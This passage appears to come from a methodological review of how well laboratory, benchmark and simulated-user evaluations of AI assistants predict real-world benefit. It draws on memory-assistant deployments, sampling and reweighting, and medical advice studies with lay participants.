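Mitchell found no general exaggeration of this kind. On a scale from −1 to 1, laboratory and field effects both averaged 0.17, and the average difference between them was only 0.01. But the differences had a standard deviation of 0.18, so for any one topic the field effect could easily be twice the laboratory effect or close to zero. A company deciding whether to buy an assistant for its staff cares about one effect rather than the average of 217, so the spread matters more to it than the correlation.

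These figures probably make single studies look more dependable than they are. Each of Mitchell's effects pools several studies, which removes much of the chance error found in a single experiment with twenty participants. His pairs also come only from topics that researchers had studied in both settings. Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, found a similar correlation of 0.73 in social science experiments, but they warn that the ad hoc way researchers assemble such comparisons may distort it.

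The figure of 0.89 may not apply to assistants that people use at work, because the correspondence varied within that branch too. Laboratory studies of performance evaluation predicted field results less well than studies of other topics. For coding assistants, results appeared to change direction between Google's laboratory study and METR's first field experiment, although the setting was not the only difference between the two.

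### Why memory results can reverse

The best-known reversal between laboratory and natural settings in memory research involves prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. *Transparent Meta-Analysis of Prospective Memory and Aging* reports that older adults did worse than younger adults in the laboratory, by up to 1.13 standard deviations, but better in natural settings, by 0.53 standard deviations or more. Someone who saw only the laboratory results would expect a reminder app to help older people most, but younger people may miss more appointments in daily life.

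Part of the reversal may come from the type of cue rather than the setting. The laboratory figure of 1.13 comes from tasks cued by an event, such as pressing a key when a certain word appears, while the figure of 0.53 comes from tasks to be done at a set time, such as telephoning at two o'clock. Schnitzspahn, Kvavilashvili and Altgassen (2018), in *Redefining the pattern of age-prospective memory-paradox*, therefore gave the same people both kinds of task in the laboratory and in daily life. They found that the pattern depended on both the type of cue and the setting.

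Different measures can also create a false conflict between laboratory and everyday findings. In laboratory studies, people had usually done better at recognising items than at recalling them, while studies of everyday memory often found the opposite. Kvavilashvili and Ellis describe how Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith explained the discrepancy in 1994. Laboratory researchers had counted how many of the original items people got right, while everyday researchers had calculated what share of people's answers were right. Participants in recall tests could also leave out anything they were unsure of, whereas recognition tests usually forced them to choose. By varying both factors, Koriat and Goldsmith produced the everyday result in a laboratory.

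These cases make the second premise harder to prove than it first appears. When field and laboratory studies of an assistant produce different results, the researcher has to check that both used the same task and scoring method before attributing the difference to the setting.

Some factors that a memory researcher would remove matter when testing whether an assistant is useful. Kvavilashvili and Ellis note that participants in prospective memory studies done at home may use reminders, which spoils the studies as tests of memory. But an assistant has to improve on the methods people already use, including those reminders.

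### Is field testing "worth the hassle"?

Researchers who study mobile devices have also disputed whether field tests reveal usability problems that laboratory tests miss. In *Is It Worth the Hassle?* (2004), Kjeldskov, Skov and colleagues tested a handheld system for patient records with twelve nurses. Six did set tasks in rooms fitted out to resemble a hospital ward. The other six used the system on a real ward during their morning work, without set tasks. The laboratory test found 36 of the 37 problems identified in total, and the ward test found 23, only one of which the laboratory test had missed.

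Nielsen, Overgaard and colleagues answered with *It's Worth the Hassle!* (2006). They tested another mobile system in the laboratory and the field, using the same procedure. This time they found significantly more problems in the field, including some involving mental workload and interaction style that the laboratory test had missed.

The difference in procedure may explain much of the disagreement. Nurses doing their normal work use only the functions they need that morning, so faults in unused functions stay hidden. This is a disadvantage of field testing for a designer who wants a complete list of faults. But if a hospital wants to know whether the system helps, it matters that nobody used a function, and a count of faults would not include that.

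Ten years after the first paper, Kjeldskov and Skov reviewed the debate in *Was It Worth the Hassle?* (2014) and found no definite answer. They proposed that researchers ask when and how, rather than whether, to do field studies, and called for longer studies in people's own surroundings. Both earlier comparisons had counted usability problems in short sessions, so neither could show whether people would still be using the system a month later.

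### Direct questions and a four-month deployment

Developers commonly test an AI assistant's memory without users. They give the model a record of earlier conversations, ask it questions such as "What upbeat artist did the system recommend?", and count the correct answers. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) examined whether higher scores on such tests correlate with greater user satisfaction.

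Forty people kept a diary for four months by chatting with "Luke", an assistant built on the language model GPT-4.1-mini. They rated each of the 1,872 sessions from 1 to 7. In each session the assistant had one of seven kinds of memory, chosen at random, which makes this a field experiment. In the simplest condition the model received only a summary of earlier conversations. In three others it also received the most important 10% or 50% of the earlier messages, or all of them. In the remaining three it searched those same pools for the ten most relevant messages.

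On existing tests with direct questions, accuracy across the seven kinds of memory ranged from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with all the earlier messages. Satisfaction hardly differed, with the average rating in every condition within 0.06 standard deviations of the average for the summary alone. The ratings did rise with other features of a session, such as longer replies and replies that named specific details, so they were not just noise.

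This result applies only to memory beyond a summary, since every condition included a summary. Participants could also read summaries of their past conversations before they began. A diary may not require the assistant to know many facts, and a project manager who has to find out what a client agreed to in March might value the extra memory far more. The analysis of satisfaction left out 11 of the 40 users, most of them because they gave nearly the same rating every time.

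Sumida and colleagues then looked for moments when memory visibly mattered, such as when a user asked "Do you remember...?" or the assistant brought up an earlier topic. They confirmed 147, about one for every 73 user messages. In four of the existing tests they examined, 15% to 24% of user messages had a memory question attached, more than ten times the rate in actual use. The test writers had not sampled situations from use, which is the failure Brunswik warned about. The true gap is probably smaller, since the search could find only explicit references to earlier conversations.

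Sumida and colleagues built a new test from 72 of these moments in which the user had referred to an earlier conversation. In one, a user planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended. The model had all the earlier messages available, but it replied that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind and did not mention any of the musicians. When the researchers asked it directly which artists it had recommended, it named them correctly.

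Across the 72 moments, the model answered 78.8% of direct questions correctly, but only 7.9% of the same facts appeared in its ordinary replies. The 71-point gap that Sumida and colleagues emphasise exaggerates the fault, because a good reply would not contain every fact. Their own example of an ideal answer about the music names just one musician. A fairer measure is whether the reply showed any memory of the topic, which it did in 22.2% of cases. The newer model GPT-5.5 reached 53.4% with only the summary, so much of the weakness was specific to the older model. More stored conversation did not produce a matching improvement in any of the three models they tested.

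Users were about half a standard deviation more satisfied in sessions where the reply showed memory of the topic, while accuracy on direct questions had almost no relation to satisfaction. This evidence is weak because it comes from 48 sessions with 16 users, and whether a reply showed memory was not randomized. Users may simply have been happier in conversations that were easier for the model to follow.

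How much a direct-question test can predict also depends on the assistant. Someone wearing Memoro who asks "What was the third thing?" is asking a direct question, so accuracy on such questions reflects that person's needs better than those of someone chatting with Luke.

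## Who takes part, and whom the result describes

Brunswik complained that psychologists chose participants carefully but situations carelessly. Researchers who test AI assistants are often careless about both. The twenty people who tried Memoro were aged 18 to 32, with an average age of 23.4, and all spoke fluent English and had normal or corrected hearing. Zulfikar and colleagues recruited them through email lists, word of mouth and snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. Yet the researchers name older people as a group that might benefit more from such an assistant, and they suspect that their participants were unusually familiar with technology like voice assistants.

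A sample is representative if it resembles the target population, the people the conclusion is about, in the traits that affect the result. A larger sample is not necessarily more representative. Testing Memoro on 2,000 students would only give a more precise answer about students. Recruiting in many countries does not guarantee a representative sample either. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on tailoring language models to individual users, invited back 1,500 people from an earlier study that covered 75 countries. The 530 who returned lived in 32 countries, but nearly half lived in the United Kingdom or the United States.

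Random sampling decides who takes part in a study, while random assignment divides the participants into groups. In *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, Degtiar and Rose (2021) describe a study that does both as ideal but usually infeasible. Most experiments randomise only the assignment, which protects internal validity but does not make the sample representative. Degtiar and Rose also report that the error from using an unrepresentative sample in a randomised trial can be larger than the error from not randomising assignment in a study with a representative sample.

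### When an unrepresentative sample misleads

An unrepresentative sample can still give the right answer. Degtiar and Rose explain that if the setting, the assistant and the outcome are the same inside and outside the study, the estimated average effect is biased only when people's likelihood of taking part is correlated with how much the assistant helps them. Leaving left-handed people out of a study of Memoro would not bias the result, because handedness does not affect whether a spoken answer helps.

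The effect here is the difference the assistant makes to people's performance, not the performance itself. If, for example, younger people remember eight facts unaided and ten with an assistant, while older people remember four and six, both groups gain two facts. A study of only younger people would then get the gain right for both groups but badly overestimate how much older people remember. In percentage terms, however, the younger group gains 25% and the older group 50%, so whether the effect differs between groups can depend on the scale.

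The most obvious reason people respond differently to memory assistants is that some need more help than others. Only four of Memoro's twenty participants rated their memory for things they hear as somewhat bad, and none rated it worse. Four participants preferred having no assistant, including the only two who had called their memory "extremely good". The other two had never used voice assistants, which suggests that experience matters as well. But at least three of the seven participants who had never used one preferred some version of the assistant. The numbers are too small for either pattern to be more than a hint.

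Age is harder to reason about because several other traits change with it. Older people more often have a word on the tip of their tongue, so they may need help more often, but they may also have more trouble hearing the answer or learning when to press the button. Researchers also can't assume that older people forget more in daily life, given the reversal in studies of remembering to do things later. The overall effect of age could be positive or negative, and only a study that includes older people can show which.

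Users' language affects how well the assistant itself performs. In its developers' tests on recordings of people reading English aloud, the speech recognition in *REMORA*, a memory assistant for phones and web browsers, got 5.7% of words wrong in the clearer recordings and 12.3% in a set with more difficult speakers and recording conditions. Recognition errors cause a memory assistant to store wrong facts, so people whose speech it recognises poorly are in effect testing a worse product. People from different cultures may also use the same device differently. *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024) cites research in which Arab users treated the output of fitness trackers as advice, while users in Western countries treated it more like instructions.

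### Reweighting a sample

If researchers know the effect in each group, they can calculate the average effect in a population with a different mix of groups:

effect in the population = Σ (share of group g in the population × effect in group g)

The sum runs over all groups. Suppose a memory assistant raises a recall score by 0.2 for younger people and 0.6 for older people.

| | Effect | Share of the sample | Share of the population |
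|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 0.2 | 90% | 30% |
| Older people | 0.6 | 10% | 70% |
| Average effect | | 0.24 | 0.48 |

In the sample, the average effect is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24. In the population, it is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48. A researcher who reported the sample average would understate the benefit by half, even if the experiment had no other flaw.

The error can also run the other way. *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2022) works through a simulated medical trial in which patients with a certain mutation respond better to the treatment. These patients make up 75% of the trial but only 30% of the patients a doctor would treat, so the trial overstates the benefit.

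In practice, researchers usually apply the formula by weighting each participant by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the example, each older participant gets a weight of 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 and each younger one a weight of 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3. These unequal weights make the result less precise. In a sample of twenty, two older people would determine 70% of the result, and by a standard approximation, the weighted average would be about as precise as a simple average of four people. If the researchers had recruited ten younger and ten older people instead, it would be about as precise as a simple average of seventeen. It is therefore better to decide before recruiting which groups the result has to cover.

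Reweighting also requires data on the target population's traits, but nobody outside the study has to try the assistant. Colnet and colleagues show that the weights must account for every trait that both changes the effect and differs between the sample and the target population. Adding a trait that differs between the two but does not change the effect, such as handedness in the Memoro case, makes the estimate less precise without correcting any bias.

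Weighting also requires participants to respond like non-participants with the same recorded traits, which is harder to meet. Weighting by age, for example, uses a 75-year-old who answered a university's email to represent all 75-year-olds, including those who never read email. If enthusiasm for gadgets changes the effect and the researchers did not measure it, the weighted result can still be wrong.

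### Why reweighting cannot help Memoro

Reweighting cannot correct for a group that is missing altogether. Memoro's sample contained nobody over 32, so the weight for older people would be their share of the population divided by zero. The underlying problem is that the study has no data on how the assistant affects older people. In the invented population, the average effect would be 0.48 if older people gained 0.6, 0.06 if they gained nothing, and −0.08 if the assistant confused them enough to lower their score by 0.2. Data from younger people are equally consistent with all three possibilities.

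Degtiar and Rose call the missing condition "positivity of selection", which requires that every kind of person in the target population, as defined by the traits that change the effect, have some chance of being in the study. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications to Generalize or Transport* (2022) describes this condition in terms of ranges. For example, results from patients with a body mass index above 35 do not carry over to people who are merely at risk of obesity, because their values all fall below that range.

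Researchers can get around the condition in two ways, each with a drawback. One is to assume a pattern and extend it. If the effect were 0.20 at age 20 and 0.25 at age 30, a straight line would predict about 0.48 at age 75, but that prediction would rest almost entirely on the assumption of a straight line, since no participant was within forty years of that age. The other is to change the question. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) offers a method that alters the target population on some traits and keeps it fixed on others, so that it overlaps better with the trial. That may be a sensible compromise for a trial with too few very old patients, but for Memoro the trait to alter would be age, and the answer would no longer be about the people Zulfikar and colleagues had in mind.

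### Who gets studied

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan strengthened existing complaints about narrow samples in *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010). They pointed out that behavioural scientists routinely make claims about human psychology after studying only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They reviewed comparative research and found that experimental results vary substantially between populations.

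In *How WEIRD is CHI?* (2021), Linxen, Sturm and colleagues applied the critique to human-computer interaction. They examined 2,768 papers with human participants published between 2016 and 2020 at CHI, the field's leading conference. Western samples supplied 73% of the findings, though the West holds less than 12% of the world's population, and 102 countries supplied no participants. Only a third of the papers described participants' education, and in those about 70% of participants had been to college. Convenience probably explains much of this. According to *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), in 81.2% of CHI papers the participants came from the country where the researchers worked. Researchers have continued to recruit close to home since the critique. In *Beyond the Pocket* (2025), an international survey of where people wear their devices, most of the 300 respondents came from countries close to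 the researchers or to their professional networks.

These counts show who takes part, but not whether the findings apply to other people, which depends on whether the effects differ between groups. Nationality is also a crude measure, as Linxen and colleagues acknowledge, because people within a country vary widely. In a study of a memory assistant, twenty retired people from one American town might be more informative than students from twenty countries.

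*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow an AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In 20 of them, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. The studies averaged about 309 participants, fifteen times as many as Memoro's, so size was not the main weakness. In about half of the studies, the researchers acknowledged the lack of expert participants as a limitation.

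Lay people are the right participants for some assistants, such as one that recommends films, so the figure of 20 out of 22 overstates the problem. The 45% of studies that set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise are a better indication. This mismatch probably affects the results, because Raees and Papangelis also report that people who know little about a task tend to rely more on AI advice, especially when the task is complex. A hospital that relied on experiments with crowd workers might therefore expect its doctors to accept more bad advice than they would.

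### Stand-ins for disabled users

Researchers sometimes test an assistant intended for disabled people on people without the disability, who are easier to recruit. A familiar example is testing a navigation aid on blindfolded sighted people. These participants lack the skills that blind people build up over years, such as using a cane or listening for traffic. They may find the aid far more helpful than a blind person would, because they have more trouble getting around without it. They may also find it less helpful than a blind person would, if the aid depends on skills that only blind people have.

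Memoro's participants had healthy memories, but the packed scripts made them forget, so they did not have to pretend to have a memory disorder. Overloading a healthy memory reproduces one symptom of impairment and leaves other abilities intact. Zulfikar and colleagues note that participants could notice a wrong answer from the assistant and ask again in different words. Doing so takes some memory of the original facts. REMORA's developers stress that people with impaired memory have no independent copy of the facts to check an answer against, so they are likely to act on an error. An error rate that is a nuisance for healthy users could therefore be dangerous for impaired ones, and a test with healthy users would not reveal the difference.

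People with memory loss may also forget that they own the device or what the button does. Memoro's participants practised immediately before each conversation, which removes that obstacle for everyone.

REMORA is meant for people with mild cognitive impairment, Alzheimer's disease or age-related memory decline, and its developers came closer to testing it on them. Ten people with self-reported memory difficulties tried it in scripted sessions, but nobody checked for a diagnosis. In a separate survey by the same team, 46 of 50 people said they forgot important points from conversations at least sometimes, so this kind of self-report excludes hardly anyone. The paper's abstract calls the ten "memory-loss users", which is stronger than the recruitment supports. The developers say that the samples, which came from one city and largely from one institution's network, do not support conclusions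 about other populations or about healthcare.

Before disabled people take part, non-disabled stand-ins can check whether the microphone works and the instructions make sense, which spares later participants wasted or risky sessions. The stand-ins' results are weak evidence of how much the assistant will help the people it is for.

### What a narrow sample is good for

A fault that one user runs into is real, whoever the user is. *Memento* (Kim, Yang and Kaufman, 2026) presents an assistant for an augmented-reality headset, which overlays digital content on the wearer's view of the room. The assistant stores the wearer's questions along with the place, time and activity, and brings up fresh answers when a similar situation recurs, such as the weather forecast as the wearer gets ready to leave. Nine volunteers tried it. They were seven men and two women aged 25 to 36, with backgrounds in computer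 science, mathematics and physics. One of them found that the assistant had mistaken a square grocery bag for luggage and suggested a travel time. The wearer had stood so close to the bag that the camera captured little else. A nationally representative sample would not have made this discovery more useful. REMORA's ten testers also exposed problems with background noise, overlapping speech and questions worded differently from the stored record.

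The sample limits which faults a study is likely to find. Memento's wearers select things by turning their head and pinching their fingers. A test with nine adults in their twenties and thirties is unlikely to reveal that the gesture is painful for people with arthritis or unreliable for people with a tremor. It also cannot show how common a fault is among the eventual users.

Researchers also defend narrow samples by saying that they are testing a mechanism that works the same way in everyone. This is often reasonable. A one-word answer takes less time to hear than a sentence at any age, so Memoro's shorter answers should save older listeners time too. But researchers need evidence that the mechanism is the same in everyone. In *REFLECTing SPERET* (2025), a study of research ethics in eye tracking, one researcher assumed that all humans are "very very similar in their basic perception and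 cognition", and another admitted to testing mostly students whom the team knew. Even simple perception can vary, as with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Research in the 1960s found the illusion strongest among Western participants and absent in some foraging societies.

### Volunteers in the field

Moving a study out of the laboratory makes the situations more natural but does not make the participants more typical. In Memento's field deployment, volunteers used the headset at home or in other everyday indoor places over two to four days. The deployment had fewer than half as many participants as Memoro's laboratory study, and their range of ages and occupations was just as narrow. Small samples are common in deployments because each participant needs equipment and support for days or weeks.

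A deployment may even attract a less typical group than a laboratory study, because wearing a headset at home or letting an app record family conversations is a bigger commitment than spending an hour in a university room. In REMORA's survey, 18 of the 50 respondents said they would not feel comfortable with an assistant listening to their conversations, even with consent. Such people will seldom volunteer for a deployment, so its results describe those who do not mind being listened to.

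That is fine for advising people who already want the assistant. An organisation that plans to offer it to everyone has to count the effect on people who refuse it as zero. If the effect among willing people were 0.48 and 36% refused, as in the survey, the average over everyone would be 0.64 × 0.48, or about 0.31. Even 0.31 is optimistic, because it counts everyone who answered "maybe" as willing.

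Participants also drop out, and seldom at random. Degtiar and Rose give the example of a drug trial that patients with severe side effects leave, which makes the drug look easier to tolerate than it is. People who found an earpiece uncomfortable would likewise leave a study of it, and METR lost some programmers from its second experiment because they declined to work without AI. Only about a third of the original participants came back for *PRISM-X*. Researchers can limit the bias by recording everyone's age, need and experience at the start and comparing those who stayed with those who left. Even if the two groups match on those traits, the people who left may still be the ones the assistant helped least.

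## From success in a session to usefulness in a day

Even a study with the right participants can mislead about daily life if it skips steps a person must go through to benefit from a capable assistant. The person has to need help, have the device within reach, decide to ask, get a correct answer in time and act on it. A laboratory session usually guarantees the first two and strongly encourages the third.

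### A model of daily benefit

A simple model multiplies the steps together:

H = N × d × a × r × u

H is the number of times per day the assistant helps, and N is the number of occasions when the person needs help. The other terms are the chances that the device is at hand (d), that the person then asks (a, the uptake), that the answer is right and in time (r), and that the person acts on it (u). An occasion should count towards N only if the person's usual means, such as a notebook, would have failed.

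Suppose the owner of an earpiece has six such occasions a day, wears it for 70% of them, asks on half of those, and acts on 90% of the right answers. If the earpiece is right 84% of the time, like Memoro's Query Mode, it helps about 1.6 times a day (6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.84 × 0.9). The same earpiece would help about 4.5 times a day (6 × 0.84 × 0.9) if the owner always wore it and always asked.

Perfect accuracy would raise the 1.6 moments only to 1.9, while asking on 80% of occasions instead of half would raise them to 2.5, so a developer who keeps improving the model may be working on the wrong step.

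The multiplication is exact only if researchers measure each chance among the occasions that passed the earlier steps. Suppose the earpiece answers 95% of easy questions and 73% of hard ones correctly, and both kinds are equally common, so its average accuracy is 84%. An owner who asks on 20% of the easy occasions and 80% of the hard ones still asks half the time, but only 77% of the answers are correct.

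Errors and the burden of use must then be subtracted from the total. In Zulfikar and colleagues' laboratory study, 10% of Query Mode's answers were false, and a third of those false answers occurred because the software had misheard someone. If the earpiece owner, who asks 2.1 questions a day, gets false answers at the same rate and again has a 90% chance of acting on each answer, the owner will act on a false one more than once a week. If each mistake does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the 1.6 moments fall to about 1.0, before counting the trouble of wearing and charging the device.

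With Queryless Mode's rates of about 71% right and 26% false, the same calculation gives a result slightly below zero. Asking more often would then leave the owner worse off, so frequent use alone does not prove a benefit. A current language model would make fewer errors than Memoro's did. The harm assigned to a mistake in this example is also invented, and the real harm might be nothing for a forgotten book title but outweigh a year of right answers for a dose of medicine.

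Knowing a subject does not reliably protect people from accepting false answers about it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports 736 decisions by 46 physicians on questions about skin conditions. Nobody had told the physicians that some of the model's answers were wrong. The model made them more accurate overall, but it also led them to accept wrong answers.

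Outside the laboratory, people may also ignore advice. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 online workers, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 30 (48%) had followed the advice and 12 had checked it elsewhere. Both rates were lower than for search engines. If the earpiece owner also acted on only 48% of right answers, the benefit would fall from 1.6 moments a day to about 0.8. Medical advice differs from a forgotten name, though, and some people who ignored it may have been right to.

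Whether the device is at hand depends partly on its form. *REMORA* uses phones and web browsers because an assistant that needs special glasses or a headset reaches only people who can "obtain, wear and tolerate" the hardware. A phone in a coat pocket may still be out of reach when the user needs it.

### How often people ask

The 20 people in the Memoro laboratory study made 392 requests, or about 20 each in a session of roughly an hour. For the later field study, Zulfikar and colleagues report more than 460 "memory interactions" by ten people over ten days. That is about 4.6 per person per day, so an hour in the laboratory produced as many requests per person as about four days of ordinary life.

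The field participants each recorded only about 1.4 hours of speech a day, so part of the difference may come from how little they talked. But even per hour of recorded speech, they had just over three interactions. The laboratory hour included arithmetic and questionnaires, so the rate during the conversations was well above 20 an hour.

The two counts may not measure the same thing. In the laboratory, each request was one press of a button. The project's description of the field study does not define a "memory interaction", and the newer version also gave unprompted reminders and daily summaries. People asked for help less than 4.6 times a day if the count includes those, but they may have asked more often if one interaction could contain several questions. The field participants were also 60 to 86 years old, while nobody in the laboratory was over 32. Ten days may also be too short for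 the novelty to wear off.

Neither study measured how often people used the assistant in daily life when they wanted to remember something. In the laboratory, the scripted questions largely determined the number of requests. In the field, a log records what people asked, but not the times they forgot a name and let it go. To estimate uptake, researchers could message wearers at random moments and ask whether they had wanted to remember something in the past hour, whether the device was on, and whether they had used it.

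### Demand characteristics and required use

People in a study look for clues about its purpose and tend to act as they think the researcher wants. Psychologists call these clues demand characteristics. Dell and colleagues' interviews in Bangalore showed that an interviewer's presence can change people's opinions of a technology, and similar pressure can change how often they use it.

Memoro's participants could easily guess that the researcher expected them to use the assistant, since they had just practised with it and had its trigger key in front of them. The study had no condition without this pressure, so nobody knows how many of the 392 requests participants made to meet that expectation. Researchers could test for this by telling half of the participants that the study is about conversation and mentioning the assistant only as something they may use.

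Even so, the effort of asking may have affected how often participants made requests. They made 150 requests in Query Mode and 140 in Queryless Mode, but only 102 with the baseline assistant, which needed a complete question each time. The baseline's long answers may also have covered several points, making some requests unnecessary.

Questionnaires can mislead too. In *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)*, Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues (2026) offered an AI tutor to a university class of 41 students and surveyed them near the end of term. All eight who replied were satisfied with it and agreed that it had helped them understand the course, although five had used it only once or twice. Three also agreed both that they trusted its information and that they did not. Rumble and colleagues suspect that these three were agreeing with the survey's statements regardless of their content.

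Some studies require participants to use the assistant. This makes sense when researchers want to know what happens once people ask, but it sets uptake to 1 and includes people who would normally have asked someone else or who already knew the answer. The measured effect can therefore be larger or smaller than the effect among people who choose to ask.

### Medical advice from capable models

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, show how much can go wrong after a person has asked an assistant for help. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, with backgrounds similar to those of the national population. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance.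 Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case.

Participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. They were randomly assigned to use one of three language models or to a control group. Those with a model had to consult it at least once per scenario. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers.

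| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer when it received the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models alone succeeded in 94.9% of cases on average. The success rate fell by more than a quarter when participants described the case themselves, then by at least half of what remained between the conversation and the final answer. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model. If a third of the people with a model succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

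Part of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list. This favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group is more reliable because both groups did the same task.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario did not mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one had written that the headache came on suddenly, which a patient may not know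 is important.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, so people picked only slightly better than they would have at random.

The models were much less accurate at choosing a course of action than at diagnosis. Alone, they chose the right one in 56.3% of cases. Participants with a model did so in under 44.2%, about the same as the control group, so the models had no detectable benefit or harm. All groups tended to underestimate how serious the case was. This result matters more than the one about diagnosis, because a person who goes to the right hospital department benefits even without learning the name of the illness.

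Bean and colleagues then checked whether simpler tests would have predicted these results. From MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, they selected 236 about the same medical conditions as the scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

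The experiment is itself a laboratory study. Participants received £2.25 to play someone who was ill. They felt no pain or fear, could not press their stomach to find out where it hurt, and would not suffer for a wrong choice, but they had a written list of symptoms, which real patients lack. Real patients might therefore describe their illness better or worse than these participants did. The study supplied the need, the device and the decision to ask, so it tested only the last two steps of the daily model. Even in those steps, participants only had to choose "ambulance" on a form, which is much easier than calling one.

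### Newer models and other users

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Given a complete description, the models already named conditions correctly 94.9% of the time, so newer models have little room to improve at that task. Newer models could still improve considerably by asking better questions and giving clearer advice, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better scores on medical tests will lead to better results for users.

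The obvious check is to repeat the experiment with newer models and real people. Huazhong University of Science and Technology registered such a trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which ran from April to July 2025 with 6,360 participants. According to Veeva's listing, the researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the Chinese language model DeepSeek or a search engine, and planned to compare each participant's answers with their unaided first guesses. That design can show whether an assistant improves a person's judgement, but it too relies on written cases.

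Other tests of newer models have no human participants. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that needed only home care. But such figures depend on the test format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared an exam format, in which models had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions, with messages like those a patient might write. The measured failure rate differed between the two, so a poor exam result may partly reflect the ban on questions.

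Doctors normally do this questioning. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests of medical LLMs start after the hardest part, which is turning a patient's vague complaint into an orderly case. It proposes testing whether a model asks about danger signs before giving advice, using conversations that begin with incomplete, misspelled messages and reveal those signs gradually. A model that reliably asked could prevent the first loss in Bean and colleagues' experiment, but not necessarily the second, in which people were given the right suggestion and did not use it.

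People with more medical knowledge have gained much more from language models. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), a randomised trial with 68 participants, students with a model found the correct main diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, while those without one found it in 32.4%. The students probably knew which findings to type in and how to judge the replies.

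The design of the interaction may help too. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) tested an assistant that made a diagnosis independently of the clinician, then summarized where the two agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians averaged 82% or 85%, depending on whether they or the AI went first, compared with 75% with their usual resources. The AI alone scored 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People using a capable model therefore do not always lose the benefit of its ability, at least when they are clinicians and the system shows them the disagreements directly.

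### Simulated users as substitutes for people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. Their behavior also varied too little. Each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario ran ten times, and in 26 of them the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never.

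A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios cause trouble. This one did so only weakly for the course of action, where a simulated score ten points higher for a scenario went with a human score only two to three points higher on average. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated and human scores.

Other kinds of assistant show similar problems. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, always with the same customer-service assistant. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave their details at the start and seldom objected when the assistant made a mistake, and the assistant succeeded more often with them. On an index of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored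 76 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. The people were also acting, so the comparison does not show how either group differs from customers with their own money at stake.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overstated the assistant's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from simulated results would not correct them. The assistant's success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a developer who relied on simulation would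 know least about how the assistant serves those speakers.

Rumble and colleagues tested an AI tutor in more than 14,000 simulated interactions before offering it to students. In the simulation, the tutor's feedback to learners met the target for appropriateness, but only three of the eight students agreed that it adapted well when they were unsure. One student resorted to pasting the tutor's own words back to it to move the conversation along. The simulated learners' confusion and motivation came from the same family of formulas that the tutor used to detect them, so the test was partly circular. Two students also ran into repeated quiz questions, a fault the simulation had missed. However, the simulation rated the quiz questions as less relevant to the course than the students did, so it did not always overrate the tutor.

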